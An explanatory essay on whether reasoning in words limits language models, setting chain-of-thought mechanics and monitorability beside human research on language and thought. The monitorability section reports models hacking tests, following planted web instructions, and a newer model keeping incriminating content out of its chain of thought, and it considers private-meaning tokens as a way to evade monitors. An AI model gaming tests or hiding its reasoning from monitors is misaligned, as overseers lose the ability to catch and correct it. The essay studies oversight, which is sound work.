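# Does reasoning in natural language limit what AI models can think?

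## How a language model reasons in words, and what a limit would mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models. When a question is hard, the leading models write out working for their own use before answering. This working is called the chain of thought, or CoT, and it usually looks like ordinary prose. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, describes models that keep track of ideas by writing them down in English in a "scratchpad".

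Chains of thought have made models much more capable. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) credits them with most of the advances in reasoning of the past two years. They also raise an old question about people, now applied to models, of whether the language one thinks in restricts what one can think. The question is in one respect easier to pin down for models, because engineers built the process by which words enter the computation and can describe it step by step.

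### One token at a time

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden states then go up through a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of mathematical operations that adds information from earlier tokens to each hidden state and passes the results to the next layer. Nearly all leading models use a version of this design, called the Transformer. After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one as the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token.

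In the standard design, the number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass takes as many successive steps for an easy question as for a hard one. Researchers call the amount of successive computation in one pass its depth. According to Hashim, even today's best models cannot solve a complex problem in one go. Depth seems to have grown slowly, at least at OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the depth of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, from 2023.

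Suppose a school receives 17 boxes of 24 pencils, throws out 9 broken pencils and shares the rest equally among 3 classes. How many does each class get? The solution has three steps, and each needs the result of the one before: 17 × 24 = 408, then 408 − 9 = 399, then 399 ÷ 3 = 133. To answer straight away, a model has to do all three steps in one forward pass. Lower layers would have to produce something equivalent to 408, layers further up would have to subtract 9, and layers above those would have to divide by 3. A current model can probably do this, but any model of fixed depth runs out of layers if the list of steps is long enough.

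With a chain of thought, the first forward pass takes in the question and yields one token, perhaps "17". The software adds this token to the end of the text and runs the layers again, which yields "×", and so on until the text ends with "17 × 24 = 408". The 408 is now part of the input and enters at the first layer like any word of the question, so the model can use all its layers for the subtraction. Once 399 is in the text, the model can use all its layers for the division too. After reaching 133, the model writes a marker that closes the chain of thought and then writes the answer for the user, still one token at a time.

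*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written text as a form of working memory, because hidden states carry information only upwards through a model's layers. Each layer can use what the layer below it produced, for the current token and earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above. A result computed near the top can therefore get back to the bottom only as a written token. A model with 100 layers that writes nothing can perform a chain of at most about 100 dependent steps, counting one step per layer. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the chain can grow to about 100,000 steps. The paper also cites a 2024 theoretical result that a chain of thought makes a Transformer strictly more powerful, meaning it can solve problems that the same design cannot solve without one.

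### What the training rewards

A model learns to use language mostly in pretraining, when the developer adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous quantity of text, much of it written by people. A model at this stage can already write out steps if a user asks for them, and researchers found in the early 2020s that asking improves the answers. A reasoning model has had further training, so it normally works through long chains of thought. According to Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI got the first results that gave it confidence in this further training in mid-2023. The company released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

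The further training uses reinforcement learning, a form of scored trial and error. In the simplest version, the developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, lets it make several attempts, and checks only the final answer of each. The developer then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed attempts less probable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models trained this way on very many problems learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

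This procedure doesn't require good prose. An attempt at the pencil problem that ends in 133 is rewarded whether the chain of thought is full sentences in English or French, or just the figures "408, 399, 133", while a flawless explanation that ends in 131 gets no reward. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to the numbers inside the model, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer.

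The wording is still partly constrained, however. Some developers may also score the chain of thought itself, for instance to make it shorter or keep out offensive content, a practice known as process supervision. Korbak and colleagues also list less direct pressures. The same weights often write both the chain of thought and the answer, so training that makes answers look good to human raters can also change the reasoning. Pretraining also gives the model a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do, before reinforcement learning begins. That tendency is the main reason a person can follow most chains of thought today, but rewarding correct answers does not in itself preserve it.

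### Three meanings of "limit"

In *Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey of alternatives to written reasoning, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that the format of natural language limits what models can do, for two reasons. The first is redundancy. Words such as "so" and "the" are necessary to a sentence but add little to the reasoning, and the model runs a forward pass for each. The second is what they call a semantic bottleneck, the loss of information when a model must express continuous reasoning in a fixed vocabulary. Their example is nostalgia, a blend of joy, sadness and memory that is hard to describe exactly.

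The complaint about redundancy concerns cost. The complaint about the bottleneck might concern cost, or it might mean that some conclusions are out of reach altogether, and the example of nostalgia does not help to decide, because it does not identify any problem that a model would fail to solve by writing. At least three different claims can hide behind the word "limit":

- **A limit of power.** There are results that a model cannot reach by way of text, however much it writes.
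- **A limit of efficiency.** Text can reach the results, but only with more tokens, time or computing than some other medium would need.
- **A limit of learning.** Text can reach the results at an acceptable cost, but training on human writing steers the model away from the chains of thought that would get there.

Arithmetic offers a rough parallel. A clerk who knew only Roman numerals could in principle multiply any two whole numbers he could write down, so the numerals did not limit his power to multiply. But the work took him longer than it would have with Arabic numerals, and his schooling was unlikely to lead him to invent place notation, even though he had the pen and paper to use it.

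The limit of power is the strongest of these claims and the hardest to support. A failed experiment cannot establish it, because the model might have succeeded with a longer chain of thought or with better training. It calls for a proof: a problem that no sequence of tokens, of any length, would allow a given class of models to solve, but that the same models could solve by carrying their intermediate results forward in some other form. The 2024 theorem that Korbak and colleagues cite is not such a proof, since it compares writing with not writing. There is also a general reason to doubt that one exists. A hidden state is a finite list of numbers, each stored to finite precision, and one can write such a list out in digits. In principle, then, text can carry whatever a hidden state carries. What remains in dispute is how much writing this would take and whether a model could learn to do it.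 (In practice every model has a maximum length of text, so a large enough cost has the same effect as a limit of power.)

To test whether reasoning in text limits efficiency, one can take two models alike in size and training data, one that writes its reasoning and one that does not, and compare how much computing each needs to reach the same accuracy. The way the gap changes with the size of the problem is more informative than the gap at any single size. If text takes three times as much computing on small and large problems alike, a developer can supply the extra computing and still get every result. If the computing needed for text doubles with every added step while the alternative's rises by a fixed amount, even moderately large problems will need more computing than any developer has. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped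 transformers, models that run the same layers several times before each token, matched standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power. Because the standard models reached the same performance, these studies are evidence only about efficiency.

A limit of learning is easy to mistake for a limit of power, because the model keeps failing in either case. A limit of learning can arise because reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model happens to write. If the best way to set out a problem looks nothing like human text, the model may never produce it in millions of attempts, so that approach is never rewarded. A researcher could test for this by training a model on worked solutions in an unfamiliar notation. If the model then solves new problems of the same kind, in text of ordinary length, the obstacle was finding the notation. It would also be telling if chains of thought became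 both less like human prose and more effective during training. Korbak and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models rewarded for outcomes drifted away from legible English, although drift alone does not show that the stranger text works better.

A higher score for a model that reasons without words is therefore consistent with any of the three claims. All three could also be false, and the model could have scored higher because it had more computing power or better training data.

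### Latent reasoning, and why overseers want words

The main alternative to written reasoning is latent reasoning, multi-step computation that happens in hidden states and never becomes text. Some researchers call it "neuralese". Every forward pass includes a little of it. Newer designs extend it, either with loops of the kind Kahn describes or by feeding a hidden state back in as the next input in place of a token. A hidden state used this way is called a continuous thought.

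People who oversee models worry that designs of this kind may reduce monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from the available evidence, such as its chain of thought. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as how well we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also from the institute, says an agent is more monitorable when its misbehaviour is more likely to be caught.

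*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak and colleagues, is the standard argument for why it is useful that models reason in words. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They propose that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that developers can block or review an action. This has since become common, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to check both the actions and the reasoning text of another. The text can reveal an intention that the action alone would not. In the cases that Korbak and colleagues collect, models that exploited flaws in their tests or followed planted instructions often said so, in phrases such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the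 website instructed me to".

They give two reasons why a chain of thought might be informative. The first is that some tasks need more successive steps than one forward pass allows, so a model has to write its reasoning down. The second is that a model tends to write its reasoning down on other tasks too, even when it doesn't have to. That tendency could disappear if, for example, a model came to recognise that someone was reading, or a developer penalised long chains of thought. The first reason is much stronger because it depends on the model's fixed depth, which is also why it helped to write down 408 in the pencil problem.

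Korbak and colleagues concede that even a model that needs to reason in text could use tokens with private meanings or write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They also expect fewer tasks to require text as models become capable of more complex internal reasoning. That seems to be happening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

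Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model, including one whose new architecture would leave no readable chain of thought. Rejecting such an architecture may put a developer at a disadvantage, called the monitorability tax. The developer would need more computing for the same results if reasoning in words limits only a model's efficiency, but would have to give up some results altogether if it limits the model's power.

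The request for publication has had some effect. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that the European Union's code of practice turns the request into a filing to the EU's AI Office. When OpenAI released Astra, it disclosed that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there.

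## What people can and cannot think without language

Scholars have long disagreed about whether language limits human thought. Linguistic determinism is the strong claim that language fixes what people can think, so people whose language had no way to express an idea could not have it. Linguistic relativity is the weaker claim that language influences how people think, for example by making some distinctions easier to notice or remember. Both claims go back to the American linguist Edward Sapir and his student Benjamin Lee Whorf. ICT's *A tribe without numbers* recounts that in the 1930s Whorf compared English with Hopi by working with a Hopi speaker living in New York. He concluded that people who look at the same physical evidence do not all form the same picture of the universe.

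Sapir and Whorf were concerned with differences between languages. An older claim is that thinking requires some language, no matter which. *Language may indeed influence thought* traces this claim back at least to the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, and notes that it still has supporters among philosophers but few in psychology. Researchers can test Whorf's claim by comparing speakers of different languages, but to test Humboldt's they need to study people who have lost language or never had it.

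### The main positions

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), held that people think in an inner code distinct from any spoken language, in which concepts combine much as words do in a sentence. One of his arguments was that a child learning what "dog" means has to guess at a meaning and test the guess, which is possible only if the child can already represent dogs in some other way. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) are among those who still defend the idea, in *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*.

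Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that people use language mainly to share thoughts, and that it reflects the sophistication of human thinking rather than producing it. Part of their case rests on the form of languages. Common words tend to be short, and words that belong together tend to stand close together in a sentence, which makes speech easier to produce and follow. Most words also have several meanings. This would be odd in a medium of thought, since people are rarely unsure which sense of a word they have in mind. It is useful in conversation because speakers can reuse short words and context usually settles the meaning. These facts do not rule out that people also think in language, since something shaped for one purpose can serve another. Evidence from brains bears on that question more directly.

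Other writers regard language as a tool that extends thinking. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that children first speak with other people, then talk to themselves aloud, and finally talk to themselves silently, by which time they use speech to direct their own thinking. The philosopher Andy Clark compares words to pen and paper, because a word gives the mind something stable to return to. Peter Carruthers, also a philosopher, proposed that language joins information from parts of the mind that otherwise work separately. For example, people might combine their knowledge of a room's shape with their knowledge of its colours only through a phrase such as "left of the blue wall". Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence* that the main benefit is vocabulary, a stock of abstractions that earlier speakers worked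 out and that a child can learn far more easily than reinvent.

One person could consistently hold versions of all these views, believing that adults reason in an inner code, that language serves mostly for talking to others, and that number words are still indispensable for keeping accounts. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that a claim about language and thought may cover all thinking or only some kinds, and may treat language as necessary or merely helpful. It may also concern adults or only children who are learning to think. A result can refute one of these versions without refuting the others.

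### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with the most severe forms can neither build nor understand sentences. If people reasoned in sentences, those with severe aphasia should be unable to reason.

In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported the case of S.A., a man with severe aphasia who could hardly use or understand grammar but could still reason about causes and about what other people believe. A common test of the second ability is the false-belief task, in which a character leaves an object in one place, someone moves it while the character is away, and the person taking the test has to show where the character will look for it. To pass, the person has to distinguish what the character believes from what is true. Some philosophers and psychologists had thought this impossible without sentences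 like "she thinks that the ball is in the box", which S.A. could not construct.

In 2005, Varley and colleagues studied arithmetic in three men with severe aphasia. The men could not reliably tell who had done what to whom in sentences that still made sense with the two nouns swapped. But they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve problems whose answers depended on brackets. Both tasks require a person to keep track of order and structure, an ability the men had lost for English sentences but kept for arithmetic.

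Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested logic in the same way with S.A., by then 78, and G.S., a man of 50. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar and had trouble with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one task, each man saw a list of numbers beside a changed version of it (for example, 5, 7 beside 7, 5, 7) and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. The rules included adding 2 to every number, removing repeats, and moving the first three numbers to the end. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from a comparison group of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. In the other task, the men chose the missing piece of a geometric pattern. S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems, which was 2.3 standard deviations above the average for his age, and G.S. solved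 26, which was 1.8 above the average for his.

A comparison with only two patients could miss a moderate impairment. But if a kind of reasoning requires language, nobody without language should be able to do it, so even one such person who clearly can is strong evidence that it doesn't. Kean and colleagues give the same answer to earlier studies in which people with worse aphasia tended to reason worse. The brain's language areas lie close to areas used for other difficult tasks, and a stroke can damage both. Language and reasoning impairments would then be correlated even if neither ability depended on the other.

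The evidence from aphasia has a different weakness. S.A. and G.S. had each spoken English for more than 40 years before the damage. Their scores show that an adult can reason without language, but not that someone who never had language could learn to reason that way.

Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have an intellectual disability but near-typical language. Fedorenko and colleagues take this as evidence that having language does not ensure the ability to reason.

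### What the language areas do during reasoning

Researchers can study a similar question in healthy people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain cell activity. Fedorenko's group first locates each person's language areas by finding which parts of the brain respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. The group reports that these areas show little activity when the person does arithmetic, logic problems or working memory tests, or reasons about other people's thoughts.

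Mathematicians learn advanced mathematics through lectures and books, but one study found that thinking about it activated brain areas outside those for language. In 2016 the French neuroscientists Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics while they judged spoken statements true, false or meaningless. Some statements came from fields such as topology and algebra, others from general knowledge. When the mathematicians thought about the mathematical statements, the active areas were ones that also respond to simple numbers. The language areas were more active for statements about general knowledge. The mathematicians had to understand each sentence first, so the finding concerns the thinking they did afterwards.

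Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, though not all of them did every task. Reading sentences raised the signal in the language areas by 1.55 percentage points more than reading made-up words did. Working out a rule for a list of numbers raised it by only 0.26 points more than applying a known rule. The participants also read easier and harder deductive arguments. An easier one was "If the block is large, it is not yellow; the block is large; so it is not yellow." A harder one started from the same rule but concluded that the block is not large because it is yellow. People made more mistakes on the harder arguments and took longer, but their language areas were no more active.

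The language areas responded strongly to both kinds of argument, because the participants had to read them, and the comparison subtracts whatever the two kinds share. It shows that the language areas do not handle the extra difficulty of reasoning backwards, but it would miss anything language contributed equally to the easy and hard arguments. The two patients only partly fill this gap. They could not take the verbal test, so the evidence that they can deduce comes from the geometric patterns, which also require guessing at a rule.

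A Japanese study had different results. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) scanned 18 people who had used Japanese Sign Language from birth. The participants solved picture puzzles, choosing either the picture that completed a three-part story or the piece that completed a single scene. The story puzzles produced more activity than the scene puzzles in several language areas, some of which also responded when the participants watched stories in sign language. Hino and colleagues work within the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that language is primarily a system for building thoughts. They conclude that language and reasoning share three brain systems, one of which embeds structures inside other structures.

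There are simpler explanations. To complete a story, a person has to understand events and the characters' aims, which isn't necessary for filling in a missing piece of a scene. The study also averaged brain data across participants instead of locating the language areas in each person, which makes it easier to confuse those areas with their neighbours. Even if the participants did use language areas, they may not have needed them. Fedorenko and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which healthy people's language areas responded to pictures of events, though less than to sentences about the same events. People with severe aphasia still understood such pictures as well as anyone else. Healthy people seem to sometimes put what they see into words even when the task doesn't require it.

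### Exact numbers without number words

The best evidence that language matters comes from numbers. The Pirahã, a small hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers above two, and possibly none at all. Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, asked them to copy or remember quantities of everyday objects. They did well up to three and poorly after that. The spread of their answers grew in proportion to the number, so if answers for a set of 4 typically missed by half an object, answers for a set of 8 missed by about one. People everywhere make such errors when they estimate at a glance, so the Pirahã appeared to be estimating where others would count.

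Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, found something similar among the Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, who have no number words above 5. The Mundurukú could compare and add large collections of dots approximately. According to American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens*, they judged a set of 50 dots as precisely as educated French speakers. But they struggled with exact subtraction when the starting number was above 4, even with 5 − 2. Approximating quantities therefore does not depend on number words, but handling exact quantities above about four seems to depend on something the Mundurukú lack.

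Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, returned to the Pirahã to test whether number words give people the idea of an exact quantity or only help them keep track of one. They first showed people spools of thread, adding or removing one at a time, and asked how many there were. When the quantity was going down, people used the word that earlier researchers had translated as "one" for as many as six spools, so it probably means something like "few".

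They then repeated Gordon's matching tasks. In the simplest, the researcher laid out a row of spools and the participant had to put down the same number of balloons. The Pirahã did this without error, even for large sets. They made mistakes when the researcher hid the spools before they could respond, or dropped them one by one into a can.

The researchers reasoned that someone with no idea of exact quantity should accept seven balloons as a match for eight spools. The Pirahã did not accept this match. With both rows in view, they could pair each balloon with a spool and see whether any was left over. Once the spools were out of sight, they needed a way to remember "exactly eight" until they had finished the row of balloons. An English speaker can repeat the word "eight", but Pirahã has no such word. In *Numbers beyond words*, Science News quotes Frank describing number words as a "cognitive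 technology" for keeping track of large sets. On this account, number words help people remember quantities but do not change their underlying idea of number.

If that is right, people who understand exact numbers but cannot use number words should make the same mistakes. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, gave English speakers similar tasks while a second, verbal task kept them from counting. The English speakers then matched sets much as the Pirahã had. They understood exact numbers, so a missing concept cannot explain their errors.

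Not everyone accepts the conclusion about the Pirahã. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* reports that Dehaene was unconvinced and that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised possible biases in the experiment. A person can also pair balloons with spools one at a time without ever thinking of the total, so success in the simplest task may not show a concept of exact quantity. The result itself is also disputed. In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora reported errors above three even when both rows were in full view. They suggested that people in the village Frank's team visited might have scored better because of earlier lessons with number words. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three sets of Pirahã results, concludes that language helps people to recognise exact quantities above three, a larger role than that of a memory aid. The memory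 account explains the errors with hidden objects well, but it is less certain that the Pirahã have a concept of exactly eight.

The Pirahã also differ from English speakers in much besides vocabulary. They have no schools and little use for money, and either fact might account for their scores. A 2011 study by Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua who used money and lived among people who counted. The four had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their own gestures, called homesign. When they held up fingers to show how many objects they had seen, they often got the number wrong above three. They also made mistakes in matching sets. Living in a society that counts was evidently not enough for them to develop their own counting system.

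Memory aids need not be words, though. Fedorenko and colleagues note that the numeral "9" condenses nine objects as well as the word "nine" does, and that people with severe aphasia can still calculate with numerals. Mathematicians value good notation for much the same reason. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Aksenov et al., 2026) quotes A. N. Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that notation frees the mind for harder problems by "relieving the brain of all unnecessary work". The Pirahã and the homesigners may be held back by the lack of any learned system of symbols for exact quantities, of which number words are only the most common.

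### Names for colours and words for beliefs

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In 2007, Jonathan Winawer and colleagues used this distinction to test linguistic relativity. They showed people three blue squares, one above and two below, and asked which of the lower two was identical to the upper one. Russian speakers answered faster when the two lower colours had different Russian names than when they shared one. English speakers showed no such advantage.

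The researchers also had people do the task while silently repeating a string of digits, and again while holding a visual pattern in memory. Repeating digits removed the Russian speakers' advantage, but remembering the pattern did not. Language therefore seems to have helped them at the moment of choosing, presumably because they named the colours to themselves, rather than permanently altering how they saw blue. The result supports a modest form of relativity but not determinism, since English speakers could tell the same blues apart.

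Kean and colleagues warn that experiments that block inner speech are easy to misread. A verbal distraction might harm performance only because it is harder than the nonverbal distraction it is compared with. Winawer and colleagues included a nonverbal distraction, which many such studies lack. Even so, repeating sounds or words uses brain areas that control speech, which are separate from those for meaning and grammar. These experiments can therefore show that saying a name to themselves helped people, but they provide little evidence about whether people were thinking in sentences.

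Language may have a more lasting effect on how people come to understand one another. Nicaraguan Sign Language began in the late 1970s, when new schools brought deaf children together for the first time. The first pupils created a simple version, and younger pupils made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults who had learned the early version as children used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Despite decades of experience with other people, these adults failed a version of the false-belief task that required hardly any language. Over the two years of the study, some of them learned more signs for mental states and also got better at the task.

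S.A. passed such tests with almost no grammar left. The two findings are compatible if people need language to develop an understanding of false beliefs but not to keep it. Lupyan and colleagues interpret the evidence this way, and suggest that people need language for this because they learn what others think mostly by being told. Fedorenko and colleagues would agree that conversation is a rich source of information. In their view, however, this doesn't mean that people think about beliefs in words, just as learning about animals by looking at them doesn't mean that people think about animals in pictures. The Nicaraguan study does not settle the disagreement, because the people who learned the new signs presumably also had more conversations about what others think.

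### Thinking with little inner speech, and the cost of describing

Many people say they think in words because they hear an inner voice, but others report hardly any inner speech. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan, who proposed the name anendophasia for a lack of inner speech, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a great deal. The group with little inner speech remembered lists of words less well and had more trouble judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed. They did as well as the others at switching between tasks, although psychologists had believed that people use inner speech to remind themselves which task comes next.

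These results, published in 2024, suggest that inner speech helps chiefly with tasks that involve words or their sounds. But they depend on people's reports about their own minds, which may be inaccurate. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, a 2026 commentary, describes a continuing dispute over how to study such experiences. One critic, Lind, denied in 2025 that anyone had shown that some people completely lack inner speech. Someone who reports no inner voice may also use language without noticing it, so the study cannot show that half of its participants were thinking without words.

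Putting something into words can also make a person worse at a task. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. Those who described the face picked the robber out of a line-up about 25 percentage points less often. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing. A likely explanation is that people recognise a face as a whole, and a list of features ("brown eyes, thin lips") draws attention away from their visual memory of the face or partly replaces that memory.

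In 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment, following a plan fixed in advance. The loss was only 4 percentage points when people wrote the description right after the video, but 16 when they wrote it 20 minutes later, just before the line-up. The effect is therefore real, but it depends on timing and is smaller than the first study suggested.

The evidence that using words harms problem solving is weaker. Schooler and colleagues reported in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, which call for a sudden change of approach, but not at problems they could solve step by step. In 2010 Ken Gilhooly and colleagues tested 80 people, half of whom thought aloud, on both kinds of problem. Thinking aloud did no more harm on insight problems than on the others, but it did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, whether or not they required insight.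 The evidence that using words does harm is best for faces and spatial layouts, both of which are hard to describe completely.

### Objections to the communication view

Chomsky and some of his followers reject the communication view. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull (2024) argues that language creates thoughts, and that when people do use it to communicate, they communicate mainly with themselves. *Why language really is not a communication system* argues that language first evolved for some other purpose and that people later adapted it to communication. Even a correct account of its origins would not show whether adults today need language to think, which is why Fedorenko and colleagues avoid strong claims about evolution.

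A follower of Chomsky could say that aphasia destroys only the connection between an inner system of language and outward words, so S.A. still had the system he reasoned with. It is hard to see what would refute this. Accepting it also means giving up the idea that people think in English or Japanese. An inner system that survives when a man can no longer understand "The diver splashed the dolphin" is much like the code Fodor proposed.

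Evidence from children and animals is harder to reconcile with the view that reasoning never needs language. Fedorenko and colleagues list infants, crows and octopuses among the creatures that solve problems without it. But Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning*, finds no good evidence that any of them can make even a simple logical deduction, such as concluding that a toy is in the second of two boxes because it is not in the first. An animal might pass such a test by going to the more promising box, without drawing a conclusion. The evidence on infants is mixed. Kean and colleagues cite one study that found such reasoning before children can speak and another in which children still failed at two and a half. They add that young children may fail because of the test's other demands. People may need language to acquire some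 forms of logic that they can later use without it.

*Brain function in language and associated networks* describes autistic people who never learn to speak as the closest thing to a human mind without language. Some of them have normal scores on non-verbal intelligence tests, but according to the paper, their understanding of meaning never reaches typical levels, even on tests adapted for them. This is a good reason not to rely only on evidence from people who lost language late in life. But autism affects many things besides speech, so it may have caused both their lack of language and their difficulties with meaning.

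Fedorenko and colleagues cite deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign, some of whom go for years with almost no language. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Lupyan and colleagues cite the same population, noting that deaf children without a sign language have trouble reasoning about space and about other people's beliefs. The two groups largely agree on the facts, but Fedorenko and colleagues emphasise that these children can reason in complex ways, while Lupyan and colleagues emphasise that a lack of language holds them back.

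Lupyan and colleagues object that separate brain areas do not show that thinking is independent of language, since language may have shaped abilities that now run without it. They point to experiments in which people learned new categories more easily when the categories had names. They also say that none of this makes language the medium of thought. Kean and colleagues accept that language can help people learn abstract ideas, and that words can hold the intermediate results of a long piece of reasoning. *Language and Thought* (2025) defends a position between the two: no kind of thinking that researchers have tested requires language, but some inferences are much easier with it.

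### What the human evidence supports

Linguistic determinism is very probably false for adults. People who can no longer follow a simple sentence can still discover rules, calculate and reason about causes, and people whose language lacks a distinction can generally still perceive it. There is good evidence for a mild form of linguistic relativity, but its effects on perception, such as on how Russian speakers distinguish shades of blue, are small and easily disrupted.

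Words are most clearly useful as a record. The Pirahã could match eight objects in front of them but lost count when the objects were out of sight, and English speakers who could not count aloud or silently did the same. People seem to reason in some other form and use words and figures to keep results they would otherwise lose. A written record of a face or a spatial layout leaves out much of what matters, and writing it can interfere with a better memory the person already has.

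The evidence about childhood is the least settled. Some ideas seem to be ones that people rarely arrive at unless a language supplies them, judging by the Nicaraguan adults who lacked both a rich language and an understanding of false beliefs, and by the homesigners who never worked out how to count. It is unknown whether only a language could supply these ideas. Kean and colleagues say that nobody has yet done the careful comparison of words with other symbols, such as figures and diagrams, needed to find out.

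## How far the human findings carry over to models

People seem to use words as a notepad for reasoning that happens in some other form. Language models may use words differently, because a transformer differs from a brain in how it gets extra computing steps and in how it acquires concepts. Both differences affect which human findings apply to models.

### Extra steps and memory

People can keep thinking after they stop talking because signals in the brain can loop back to where they started. A standard transformer has no such internal loops, so it stops computing when it stops writing.

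The evidence from aphasia doesn't show that models can do without text. S.A., who had almost no grammar, could still discover rules because his brain could reason at length without sentences. Without text, a standard transformer has only a single forward pass to reason in. S.A.'s scores might be a better guide to designs that reuse their hidden states, since this gives them something like his ability to reason at length without sentences.

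Researchers have tried to imitate aphasia in models by switching off parts of the network. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* describes a 2025 study that located language units in 18 language models with the method neuroscientists use on brains. Switching these units off did far more damage on language tests than switching off random ones, and it disabled every task posed in words. This is weak evidence that the models lost the ability to reason, because a model that cannot read the question will fail either way. S.A., by contrast, got his problems as lists of numbers and geometric patterns. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set groups of a model's weights to zero and gave it a test based on clinical aphasia symptoms. Some of the damage resembled particular human aphasias, but the patterns of symptoms also differed in kind.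 *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for separate language functions, such as grammatical fluency, within a network that was densely entangled overall. So far, nobody has found in a model the clean division between language and reasoning that brain scans suggest in people.

The finding about words as a record carries over much better. The Pirahã lost count of spools they could no longer see, and a transformer loses a result from its top layers unless it writes the result down. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) similarly likened the chain of thought to a notebook that spares a person's short-term memory. But a model depends on writing more than a person does, because a person can often do a sum without paper by taking longer, while a standard transformer cannot take longer without writing.

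Some evidence suggests that at least the same problems are hard for people and models. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* compared the length of models' chains of thought with people's reaction times in four kinds of reasoning. Models wrote longer chains on problems that people answered more slowly, both within each kind of reasoning and across kinds. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found the same match at different effort settings, though it tested only two models from one family. The match is imperfect, however. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about sentences that confuse people, but it commonly wrote about 1,000 tokens even on the plain sentences used for comparison. The correlation probably reflects how many steps a problem needs, and it doesn't show whether people take those steps in words.

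### Concepts learned from text

Infants have some concepts before they have words for them, and they keep learning by looking and touching. A language model gets most of its concepts from text, though many models now also train on images. Language models also need a great deal of text. A person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by age 20, which is three to five orders of magnitude less than a large model's training data, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*.

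Fodor argued that a child must be able to represent dogs before learning the word "dog", but this argument has no obvious counterpart for models. Still, text can teach a learner a lot about things it has never seen. People born blind know what animals look like mostly from language, and they agree with sighted people on most points, though not on colour.

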